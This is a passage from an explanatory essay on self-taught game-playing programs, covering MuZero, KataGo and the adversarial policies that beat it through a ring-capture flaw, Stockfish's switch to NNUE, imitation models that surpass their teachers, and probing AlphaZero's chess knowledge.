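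Marcus is right about the phrase "blank slate", but his objection weakens the claims about human data less, because nothing on either list comes from human games. The supplied knowledge also passes the test that a reader of Brooks's post suggested, since the rules of Go and its symmetries exclude no good moves. AlphaGo Zero can be evidence for either view of built-in knowledge, depending on how one classifies tree search. Sutton would count it among the general methods that work best in the long run, while Marcus would count it as innate machinery.

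Marcus also questioned how far the result extends. AlphaGo Zero could not play on a board of another size, or try to lose instead of win, without retraining, whereas a person can do either immediately. Go players can also see the full state of the game, and Marcus thought the same methods would probably work for other two-player games with full information and no chance, but saw little reason to expect them to work more widely. He added that people can quickly learn the rules of a new game, while DeepMind's programs depended entirely on programmers to supply them. He expected the programs to perform worse if DeepMind removed much more of their built-in knowledge.

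### MuZero

Less than two years later, DeepMind removed one of the largest items, the rules used in search. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) described MuZero, a program that searches without being given the rules. It builds on AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero's search applies the rules to get the position after each move it considers. MuZero instead learns to predict the consequences that matter for choosing a move.

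It does this with three learned functions. A representation function turns the program's input, such as the board or the screen, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A prediction function turns a hidden state into move probabilities and a value. The search works much as in AlphaZero, except that it moves between hidden states instead of actual positions. In training, the program takes part of a game it has played, runs the dynamics function forward for five moves, and adjusts all three functions together so that the predicted rewards, values and move probabilities match what happened in the game and what the search produced. The hidden state only has to contain what is useful for choosing moves, so it need not resemble a Go board.

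MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network (16 residual blocks instead of 20). Schrittwieser and colleagues tested whether errors in the learned rules accumulate as the search goes deeper. They gave the finished program up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it benefited from the extra time as much as AlphaZero did with the exact rules. The same algorithm set a record across 57 Atari games, beating the previous best system in 42 of them. Extra search helped much less in Atari, and the improvement levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate.

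This result counters Marcus's claim that a system able to handle both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's separate systems. MuZero handled both with less knowledge of the individual games than AlphaGo Zero had needed for Go alone, though it used tree search on Atari, which the earlier Atari system had not. Giving the search the rules had been convenient but not necessary, at least in these games.

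MuZero's designers still built in the tree search, the convolutional network and the grid-shaped input for board games. They also chose the number of simulations per move, 800 for board games and 50 for Atari. Training on board games still depended on the rules, because MuZero learned by playing inside a program that applied them perfectly, updating the board after each move and reporting a win, draw or loss at the end. MuZero could play there without limit. It also needed separate training for each game, so it lacked the flexibility that Marcus found in people.

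*What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found a limit in what MuZero learns about the rules. It tested the learned model on small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and on the Atari game Breakout. The model's predictions were less accurate for ways of playing that differed from those used to produce its training data, especially ones absent from that data. When the policy no longer guided the search and all moves were treated equally, planning with the learned model usually fell further behind planning with the true rules. MuZero's policy therefore helps keep the search close to the kinds of play the model was trained on. The exact rules of Go are equally accurate for familiar and unfamiliar moves, so they are most useful when a program needs to find moves very different from those it currently plays.

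## Go programs after 2017: added knowledge and unexpected defeats

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero's code or its trained network, so anyone who wanted to examine such a program had to build one. Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, an open-source program that follows the *Nature* paper closely. On its web page, the project estimated that recomputing AlphaGo Zero's network would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, and asked volunteers to generate self-play games on their home computers and upload them. The page also links to a network trained on human games for people who prefer a more human style, with a note that it is weaker.

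*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes a copy of AlphaZero that Facebook trained on 2,000 of its own GPUs. The program reached superhuman strength in nine days, and the whole run took about 16 days and produced some 20 million games. An earlier prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The prototype had 50 seconds per move, and the professionals had no time limit.

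These copies confirmed that self-play without human games works outside DeepMind. Early in ELF OpenGo's training, the share of professional moves that the network predicted levelled off at about 46%, but the program kept getting stronger for most of the run. Its later gains probably didn't come from playing more like professionals.

Tian and colleagues tested the program on 100 ladder positions throughout training and found that it never fully mastered ladders. Quadrupling the search to 6,400 simulations per move helped, but the program still made mistakes. The researchers suspected that convolutional networks are poorly suited to ladders and memorise particular cases.

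### KataGo and the value of built-in knowledge

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu asked how much of this computation was necessary. AlphaZero's main Go run had used about 41 TPU-years and ELF OpenGo about 74 GPU-years. Wu's program, KataGo, also started from random play and used no human games, but it became stronger than ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. Wu roughly estimated that KataGo needed a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation and at most a tenth of Leela Zero's.

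Much of the saving came from learning more from each game. AlphaGo Zero's value estimate learns only from who won. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result does not show which part of the board was responsible. KataGo's network also predicts the final score and which player will own each point on the board, so if it misjudges a corner, training corrects its predictions for that corner. The network is trained to predict the opponent's next move as well.

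Wu also changed the search. KataGo searches deeply on only a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, and it records only the deeply searched positions for training. The quick searches let it finish more games, which gives it more results to learn from, without lowering the quality of the examples used to train its policy. Another change keeps the search from abandoning promising moves too soon. Random noise may lead the search to try a good move, but if the first evaluation is poor, the search drops it. KataGo gives such moves a minimum number of simulations. If a move still looks bad, the program removes the extra simulations from the training target so that the network does not learn to repeat moves tried only for exploration.

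Other additions rely on knowledge of Go. KataGo's input marks groups with one, two or three liberties (adjacent empty points that the opponent must fill to capture the group), areas that are safe whatever the opponent does, and stones that a ladder can capture. A conventional algorithm works out the ladders from the rules, so the network does not have to learn to read them.

Wu measured each component's contribution by removing the components one at a time in training runs of about two days. The last column shows how many times as much training KataGo needed to reach the same rating without that component.

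| Component removed | Wu's classification | Elo lost | Extra training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | Go-specific | 190 | 1.65× |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | general | 176 | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and passing rules | Go-specific | 161 | 1.55× |
| Mixing quick and deep searches | general | 87 | 1.37× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | general | 74 | 1.30× |
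| Minimum search for noisy moves | general | 53 | 1.25× |

Multiplying the factors gives a saving of about 3.6 times from the general improvements and 2.6 times from the Go-specific ones, or 9.1 times in all, well short of fifty. Wu thought 9.1 was probably an underestimate, because several components became more useful as training went on, and that differences in software and hardware explained some of the remaining gap.

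The division between general and Go-specific improvements is also debatable. Ownership is a Go concept, but the idea of breaking a result into parts and predicting each one could apply to many tasks. If ownership prediction is counted as general, the general improvements save a factor of 5.9 and the Go-specific ones only 1.55.

The claim about built-in knowledge depends on whether the benefit of the Go-specific inputs shrinks as computation grows, and Wu's two-day runs are too short to show this. ELF OpenGo used about fifty times as much computation as KataGo and still misplayed ladders, which suggests that built-in knowledge of ladders was still useful at the larger scale. Ladder knowledge was also easy to supply and, because it follows from the rules, unlikely to rule out good moves.

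### Human games as places to start

Self-play also covered some openings poorly. Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, a corner sequence named after a Chinese professional, has many complicated variations in which a player needs one unusual move to avoid falling behind. A program that rarely plays these variations has little chance to learn the move.

KataGo's developers responded by using human games differently than the first AlphaGo had. According to the release notes *Experimental Neural Nets*, some networks trained with 5% to 10% human and other outside data, which supplied starting positions for self-play. A few positions came with a "hint", an unexpected but possibly good move that the search had to examine more deeply. KataGo then played on from these positions itself and learned from its own search and the results.

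A special KataGo training run, meant to solve the classic Go problem Igo Hatsuyoron 120, took this further by starting about 70% of its self-play games from positions in the problem. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, most of these positions came from variations in earlier human solutions or from lines the program had come to favor.

In this method, people suggest what to explore and the program evaluates it. KataGo does not train on the human moves themselves, so it can still reject those that lose. Here human data widened exploration, which partly answers the worry behind the human-start claim, that such data narrows it. This does not refute the claim, because that would require a controlled comparison, which KataGo's developers did not run.

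### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo became a standard tool for professionals and amateurs, but it had a serious weakness that they did not discover in years of use. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) exposed it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo.

The adversary's training resembles AlphaGo Zero's, with a few differences. In ordinary self-play, the search predicts the opponent's moves as if the opponent were the program itself. The adversary's search instead uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary learns only from its own turns, because it is meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. It starts with random weights and would lose every game to a full-strength KataGo, so Wang and colleagues began with an early, weak version. Whenever the adversary won often enough,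 they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more deeply. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its weights.

The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules, then passing as well to end the game. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass and trained a new adversary, which found a flaw in how KataGo judges the safety of its stones.

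The flaw concerns cyclic groups, which are connected stones that form a closed ring. The adversary places a few stones that look dead in one part of the board and lets KataGo form a ring around them. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring as late as move 188 with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. KataGo missed it, and losing the ring decided the game. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% most of the time, often until one move before the capture.

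Wu suggested that the network misjudges ring-shaped groups because it counts the same liberty more than once. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, layer by layer, so information about a liberty can travel around the ring and return to where it started. If the network does not detect the repetition, it will count the liberty again and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they compared nearly identical positions. Changing a single stone to open the ring barely altered the true situation but sharply changed KataGo's evaluation.

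The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting the researchers estimated to be much stronger than the best human players. KataGo lost less often with more search, but the adversary still won 82% of games at a million simulations per move and 72% at ten million. These two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. In five positions from lost games, KataGo chose a losing move even after a billion simulations.

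Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. This was just under 14% of the computation KataGo had used by then, but more than four times what Wu used for the original 2019 run.

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on the KGS server it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because under Elo a player who beats a strong opponent should usually beat a weak one. KataGo's high rating still predicts its results well against ordinary opponents, but not against one trained to exploit its mistakes.

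People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player and one of the researchers, learned it from the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based player on KGS. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Tencent's program FineArt.

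People easily recognise the danger to a large ring of stones, often without having lost one before. This suggests that they understand something about connected groups that KataGo does not, even if the contest was unfair to KataGo. The version under attack could not learn between games, whereas a person who lost this way would watch for the trap next time, and nobody has trained a program for thousands of GPU-days to exploit one particular professional.

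### Attempts to repair the flaw

In December 2022, Wu added hand-picked cyclic positions to KataGo's training, starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from them. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat a new KataGo network that used even a modest amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program. The retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move, still using a ring but in a different part of the board.

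Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer networks, along with two other defences. Even after many more months of training on cyclic positions, KataGo's May 2024 network lost 56% of games to a new adversary at 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary found a different weakness in the December 2023 network. It got KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, and the rule against repeating a position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations per move but won less often when KataGo searched more deeply.

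For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. KataGo learned to defeat nearly all the attacks it had met. But the adversary from the final round, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. It had used about a quarter as much computation as KataGo.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's explanation by replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. They trained it by self-play to roughly the level of top professionals. An adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 simulations, again by capturing a ring. The flaw therefore does not depend on convolution, though convolution may make the error more likely.

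In February 2024, Wu added positions from some of the newer attacks to KataGo's training, which may have made later networks harder to beat. Up to May 2024, KataGo learned to avoid each known version of the trap without learning the general rule that a person would infer from one or two examples.

### Would human games have prevented it?

Self-play tends to protect a program against mistakes that its own copies can easily exploit, but much less against situations that those copies never create. No strong player would normally spend a hundred moves building an attack that any competent opponent could stop, so KataGo seldom had to evaluate a surrounded ring. Tesauro had warned about this kind of gap. Tseng and colleagues also considered self-play a likely cause, although they did not rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

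Human games would probably not have filled the gap, because cyclic groups are also very rare in human play, for the same reason. Even millions of professional games would contain few of them, and even fewer in which the ring was in danger. People do not need many examples because they can trace a group of stones and count each liberty once. Game records do not describe this method and contain only the moves that result from it.

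The limited evidence available suggests that human data does not protect programs from this flaw. KataGo's developers had added outside opening variations to its training, but it was still vulnerable. FineArt shares the flaw, but Tencent has not released its code, so it provides little evidence about the effect of human games. The closest test, cited by Tseng and colleagues, comes from a group whose lead author is another researcher named Wu. The group's network, part convolutional and part transformer, learned by imitation instead of self-play. It did somewhat better on cyclic positions than a convolutional network but was still vulnerable. According to Tseng and colleagues, the training games for this network and a similar one came from both programs and people, so the result does not isolate the effect of human play.

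A cleaner experiment could use a network, released in July 2024 and available on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, that learned to predict the moves of human players of all ranks and many periods. Researchers could show it pairs of positions that differ only in whether a ring is closed. If it made the same error as KataGo, self-play would not be the only cause. If it judged both positions correctly, human games would seem more useful than expected, given how few cyclic groups they contain.

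The programs with the flaw still beat professionals in ordinary games, so these results don't show that a program could copy human play without being limited by it. They do qualify the statement that AlphaGo Zero was no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge. A program that learns from its own games avoids people's errors but is limited by the range of its experience, and people may know things outside that range.

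### How professionals changed their play

Go players learned from the programs. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and compared it with the chance after the program's preferred move. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that departed from earlier games, and these moves became associated with better decisions.

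Some of the improvement may be memorisation. A professional who memorises the opening moves a program plays most often will score well when a similar program evaluates the game, even without understanding the moves. The increase in new moves suggests that players did more than repeat old sequences accurately, but a player can also copy a new move from a program.

Either way, professionals had been missing better moves they were able to play. The old human record was therefore a poorer guide than it could have been, which fits the imitation-ceiling claim. But the record can improve. A network that copied professional games from 2021 would learn from better decisions than one that copied games from 2015, partly because the newer games contain discoveries that programs made on their own.

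## Chess engines: hand-written knowledge against learned evaluation

Chess is a better test than Go of the claim that hand-built expertise eventually loses to general methods, because self-taught programs had stronger hand-written rivals in chess. A hand-written chess program beat the world champion in 1997, and its successors kept improving for another two decades. Go programs built from hand-written rules never rose above strong amateur level.

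One of the strongest chess programs in 2017 was Stockfish, which volunteers develop and give away. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it worked. Stockfish judged a position by adding up features that chess players consider important, such as the pieces on each side, the pawn structure, the safety of the kings and whether any piece was trapped:

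v = Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

Here φᵢ measures one feature and wᵢ is its weight, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

Stockfish applied this formula at the end of long sequences of moves, which it explored by alpha-beta search. Suppose the program has found that move A leads to an even position. If it then finds that move B lets the opponent win its queen, it can drop B without examining the opponent's other replies. This shortcut never changes the result, but many of Stockfish's other search rules are rules of thumb. In null-move pruning, the program tests what would happen if it passed its turn. If its position is still very good after the opponent moves twice in a row, it stops searching that line, on the assumption that a real move would do at least as well. The assumption fails in zugzwang, where every move worsens the position, so Stockfish needs a further rule to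 detect when zugzwang is likely.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess and shogi, used none of these hand-written rules. DeepMind gave it the rules of the game and an input laid out like the board, and it learned the rest by self-play. Some earlier programs had also learned to evaluate chess positions, but they kept alpha-beta search. The best of those that learned by self-play, such as Giraffe, had reached about the level of an international master, one title below grandmaster.

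AlphaZero's kind of network is less suited to chess than to Go. Pawns move in only one direction, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and the position has no symmetries to exploit. AlphaZero still passed Stockfish's rating after four hours of training. The full run took nine hours, during which 5,000 TPUs generated 44 million games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing system can be both general and strong.

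In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In 1,200 more games from 12 popular human openings, it won 290, drew 886 and lost 24. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, but made up for this by exploring moves more selectively. Silver and colleagues also thought that its search method suited a neural network. AlphaZero averages the evaluations of many positions, so individual errors tend to cancel out. Alpha-beta search, which Stockfish uses, looks for the single best line, so one badly overrated position can determine which move it chooses.

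The match conditions drew objections, and *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) mentions the dispute. Each program had one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had designed it to spend more time on difficult moves. The version of Stockfish was a year old, played without its opening book, and had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. If each entry takes about ten bytes, that memory holds 100 million positions, fewer than Stockfish searched in two seconds. The hardware was also hard to compare, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 threads of ordinary processors.

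DeepMind dealt with most of these complaints in the final version of the paper, which *Science* published in December 2018. Stockfish now ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory. It had three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move, and could vary how long it spent on each move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

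AlphaZero scored 64% of the points in the first match, equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo, and 57% in the second, a lead of about 52. Longer thinking time leads to more draws, which pull any score towards 50%, but some of the original margin probably came from the match conditions. AlphaZero was still clearly the stronger program.

AlphaZero's win over Stockfish did not settle the claim about built-in knowledge, because hand-written evaluation was still improving. Stockfish 11, released in early 2020 and still without a neural network, was 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero, according to its release notes. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody could arrange a rematch.

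### Leela Chess Zero

The closest substitute was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the project, which began in January 2018 as an adaptation of the Go program Leela Zero. Early versions started with only the rules of chess, and volunteers' computers played the training games.

Leela and Stockfish met repeatedly in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where each season's two best programs play a 100-game final from openings the organisers choose. The table lists finals between Leela and Stockfish.

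| TCEC final | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season 14, early 2019 | hand-written | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Season 15, May 2019 | hand-written | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Season 17, April 2020 | hand-written | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| Season 18, July 2020 | hand-written | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| Season 19, October 2020 | mostly neural network | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| Season 25, October 2023 | neural network only | 52 | 48 |
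| Season 28, September 2025 | neural network only | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Leela scored 202 points and Stockfish 198 over the four finals in which Stockfish used only its hand-written evaluation. *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* describes another event, in which Leela did better. Only 26 of the 200 games in that final had a winner, so Leela must have won 19 and lost 7. These scores depend partly on the organisers' choice of hardware, because Leela needs graphics processors and Stockfish does not. Still, more than two years after AlphaZero's match, the best hand-written program was roughly level with the best publicly available self-taught program.

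None of these contests tests the human-start claim, since neither program began by copying human games.

### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

Stockfish's developers then adopted a neural network themselves. Earlier attempts to combine networks with alpha-beta search had failed because the networks were too slow. A network may judge each position better than a formula, but if it takes a hundred times as long, the program can't look nearly as far ahead. Shogi engine programmers had solved this problem with the efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE.

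NNUE is fast because a move changes very little on the board. Each input to the original Stockfish network says that a certain piece stands on a certain square while the player's own king stands on another. There are about 41,000 such inputs, but at most 30 of them are active in any position. The first layer adds together a list of 256 numbers for each active input:

a = b + Σⱼ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the list for active input j and b is a fixed starting list. When a knight moves, one input switches off and another switches on. The program can therefore update the old total instead of calculating a new one:

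a′ = a − w(old square) + w(new square)

This takes two operations on lists instead of about 30. A capture takes one more, and the program has to start again for a player only when that player's king moves. The remaining layers are very small, so the whole calculation runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, used the network by default and kept the hand-written evaluation beside it. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* (Doggers) reported an estimated gain of 130 Elo, equivalent to an expected score of 68% against the previous version. The change weakened part of DeepMind's explanation for AlphaZero's success. Silver and colleagues had questioned the belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess, but alpha-beta search now worked very well with a learned evaluation.

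The network learned to predict evaluations that another program had given to large numbers of positions, whereas AlphaZero had learned chess from scratch by self-play. At first these evaluations came from Stockfish's own searches, which used the hand-written formula, so the early networks inherited human knowledge indirectly. The developers later turned to Leela, whose team supplied billions of positions for Stockfish 14 in 2021, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, the developers had a strong Leela network rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. Stockfish's current evaluation therefore comes largely from a program that learned by self-play.

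Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation in July 2023. They explained, in a statement reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), that it was probably the best of its kind but had become unimportant. It made up about a quarter of the program's code and still handled positions in which one side was far ahead in material, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Using it there added roughly 2 Elo, and the developers expected the benefit to shrink with longer thinking time. The Chessprogramming Wiki dates the removal to Stockfish 16, released on 30 June 2023, but the release notes for that version do not mention it. The notes for Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, list it as a change in that release.

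The claim about built-in knowledge has held up well for the evaluation formula. Decades of careful work on the formula added almost nothing once a fast enough network was available, and the small remaining benefit seemed to shrink as computation increased.

Other hand-built parts have lasted. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search with many human-designed rules for deciding which moves to skip or search less deeply. Its developers have also put chess ideas back into the network's input. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 removed redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. People choose these inputs, but training determines how much each one affects the evaluation. Each of these releases gained up to about 45 Elo over the one before, although other changes contributed.

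People propose changes to the search as well. Volunteers' computers test each change over tens of thousands of games, and the developers keep it only if the results are good enough. By November 2026, this testing system had played more than 10 billion games and used over 20,900 years of processor time. A rule kept this way may have begun as a person's hunch, but massive computation selected it, so Sutton's contrast in "The Bitter Lesson" between human knowledge and general methods doesn't describe it well.

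This combination has dominated recent competition. In the TCEC final that ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It was Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row. Reckless, a newcomer, also combines alpha-beta search with a small network. Leela came third in the qualifying division with 31 points, behind Stockfish with 35 and Reckless with 34, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Stockfish beat Leela only narrowly in the final of TCEC's knockout cup in November 2026, by five wins to four, with 15 draws.

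Supporters of the claim that built-in human knowledge limits AI can argue that learned methods will replace Stockfish's hand-written search rules, as they replaced its hand-written evaluation formula. Nobody has yet shown this with ablations at several levels of computing power. Championship results cannot settle the question, because Stockfish and Leela differ in their networks and hardware as well as in their search.

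### A model that outplayed its teachers

Stockfish beats Leela even though Stockfish's network learns from Leela's evaluations. But much of Stockfish's strength comes from search, and the imitation-ceiling claim is about systems that only copy. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested that claim by training a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The model had no search and received no reward for winning. Separate runs used only games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. A rating of 1,000 is well below average on Lichess.

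The model trained on players rated up to 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,500 in games against weakened versions of Stockfish. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95% against them. The model trained on players rated up to 1,300 also outperformed everyone in its data, but the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not.

The gain came from a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choices. If the model gives move i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T it plays that move with probability

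pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as the people in its data did. As the temperature approaches zero, it always plays the most probable move.

If five players each find the one good move in a position 40% of the time, and otherwise each repeats a mistake that none of the others make, then the good move has a probability of 40% in their combined records and each mistake only 12%. Lowering the temperature favours the most common move, which here is the good one, even though each player is more likely to make a mistake than to find it. If all five players make the same mistake, it has a probability of 60%, and lowering the temperature favours the mistake instead.

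| Temperature | Good move, when mistakes differ | Good move, when all share one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 16% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

If players make the same mistakes, sampling at a low temperature makes a model trained to imitate them play worse than any of them. The method therefore needs varied data. Zhang and colleagues thought a lack of variety explained why the model trained on players rated up to 1,500 failed to surpass them.

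*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways in which a model can surpass the experts it imitates. One is voting, which the paper calls skill denoising. In skill selection, different experts know different things, and the model learns whom to follow in each situation. For example, if one player handled endgames well and another openings, a model that copied each in the right phase would beat both. In skill generalization, the model combines what it has learned to do something that none of the experts could. The researchers studied these with simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, and found that several kinds of diversity in the data helped.

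A model that copied moves without search or reward beat the best of its teachers by a wide margin. This is a counterexample to the claim that a model can't surpass the players it imitates, at least when those players are weak, because their mistakes are often careless and vary from person to person. The result probably does not extend far to experts, who study the same openings and books and so tend to share mistakes. For example, a model that averaged the games of backgammon experts from before TD-Gammon would have been more likely to choose slotting, the risky opening move that nearly all of them favoured. The limit of copying is therefore better described as what the teachers know collectively, minus the mistakes that most of them share.

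### Copying an engine instead of people

A network can also learn chess from another program instead of from people. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a network trained on evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish 16. The researchers took 530 million positions from 10 million games on Lichess and had Stockfish score every legal move in each, which produced about 15 billion scores, or 28 per position. At around a twentieth of a second per score, a single machine would have needed 24 years to do this. The network, with up to 270 million parameters, learned to predict these scores. To play, it scores each legal move once and picks the one with the highest score, without looking ahead.

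The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It was trained on positions from human games, with all the evaluations coming from Stockfish. Stockfish scored even good moves that people rarely play, so the network could learn to choose them.

The network remained about 400 Elo weaker than Stockfish, whose scores it was trained to predict, even though Stockfish spent only a twentieth of a second on each one. This fits the imitation-ceiling claim, with an engine as the expert. The network outplays most grandmasters because it was trained on the scores of an engine much stronger than they are. It falls short of Stockfish because it must estimate in one step what Stockfish calculates by searching.

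The size of that shortfall may partly reflect the network's design. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out that Ruoss and colleagues aimed to reproduce the results of a search, not to make the strongest possible player. In one example, the paper's own network, CF-240M, recognises a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely. It finds the only move that draws and correctly evaluates the position as a draw. A search may struggle with fortresses because it can look many moves ahead without reaching the end of the game.

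### What AlphaZero knew about chess

Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, examined AlphaZero's network to find out whether self-play had led it to the same ideas as people. Their study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2022.

They used a method called probing. For each position, a layer of the network produces a list of numbers, z. The researchers chose a human concept with a known value c, such as the difference in material, and looked for weights w and a constant b that made

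w·z + b ≈ c

The researchers fitted the weights on one set of positions and checked the predictions on another. If the predictions are accurate, the layer contains the concept in a form that is easy to extract. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, the same kind of formula that Stockfish's developers later deleted.

Many of these concepts could be predicted well from the trained network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. They appeared during training, at around the same time as its knowledge of openings developed rapidly. Kramnik compared games from different stages and found that between 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, AlphaZero mainly improved at understanding what the pieces are worth. By 64,000 steps it judged king safety better, and by 128,000 it was better at telling which attacks would succeed. AlphaZero began by trying every first move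 and gradually narrowed its choice, whereas human players began with a few and tried more over the centuries.

Probing shows that a network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information to choose moves. Even so, the result suggests that the programmers who wrote evaluations by hand were right about much of what matters in chess. Their formulas lost to networks because they combined these ideas too crudely and left others out.

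In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero's play that were missing from human play. They first compared the network's internal numbers for positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games, and found features in AlphaZero's games that the human games lacked. They then searched for concepts, which they defined as directions in those internal numbers that separated the line of play AlphaZero preferred from lines it had rejected.

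Most directions found this way are useless, so the researchers applied two tests. A concept had to be teachable, meaning an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves after training on examples of it. It also had to be new, meaning features from AlphaZero's games described it better than features from human games.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then solved a new set based on the same concepts. Three of them had 12 puzzles in each set and the fourth had 16. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The smallest gain was from six correct answers to seven, and the largest was from none to five.

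The study had few participants and puzzles, and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Some may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Still, the results suggest that AlphaZero had learned some things that were missing from human play but that the best players could learn. Schut and colleagues also noted a difference in aims that may explain why people had missed such moves. AlphaZero evaluates a position assuming that both sides will play as well as possible, while a grandmaster may prefer a slightly worse move that sets a human opponent harder problems.

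## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Minecraft: when chance exploration fails

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because even its worst games taught it something. Two players who place stones at random still finish a game of Go within several hundred moves, and the rules decide who has won. Many tasks give a beginner no such help. In Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, build and make tools in a world of blocks, the first useful step is usually to get a log from a tree, which means holding down the attack button for three seconds. A program that acts 20 times a second has to choose to attack 60 times in a row. If it attacks at random half the time, its chance of doing so is

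(1/2)⁶⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,150,000,000,000,000,000

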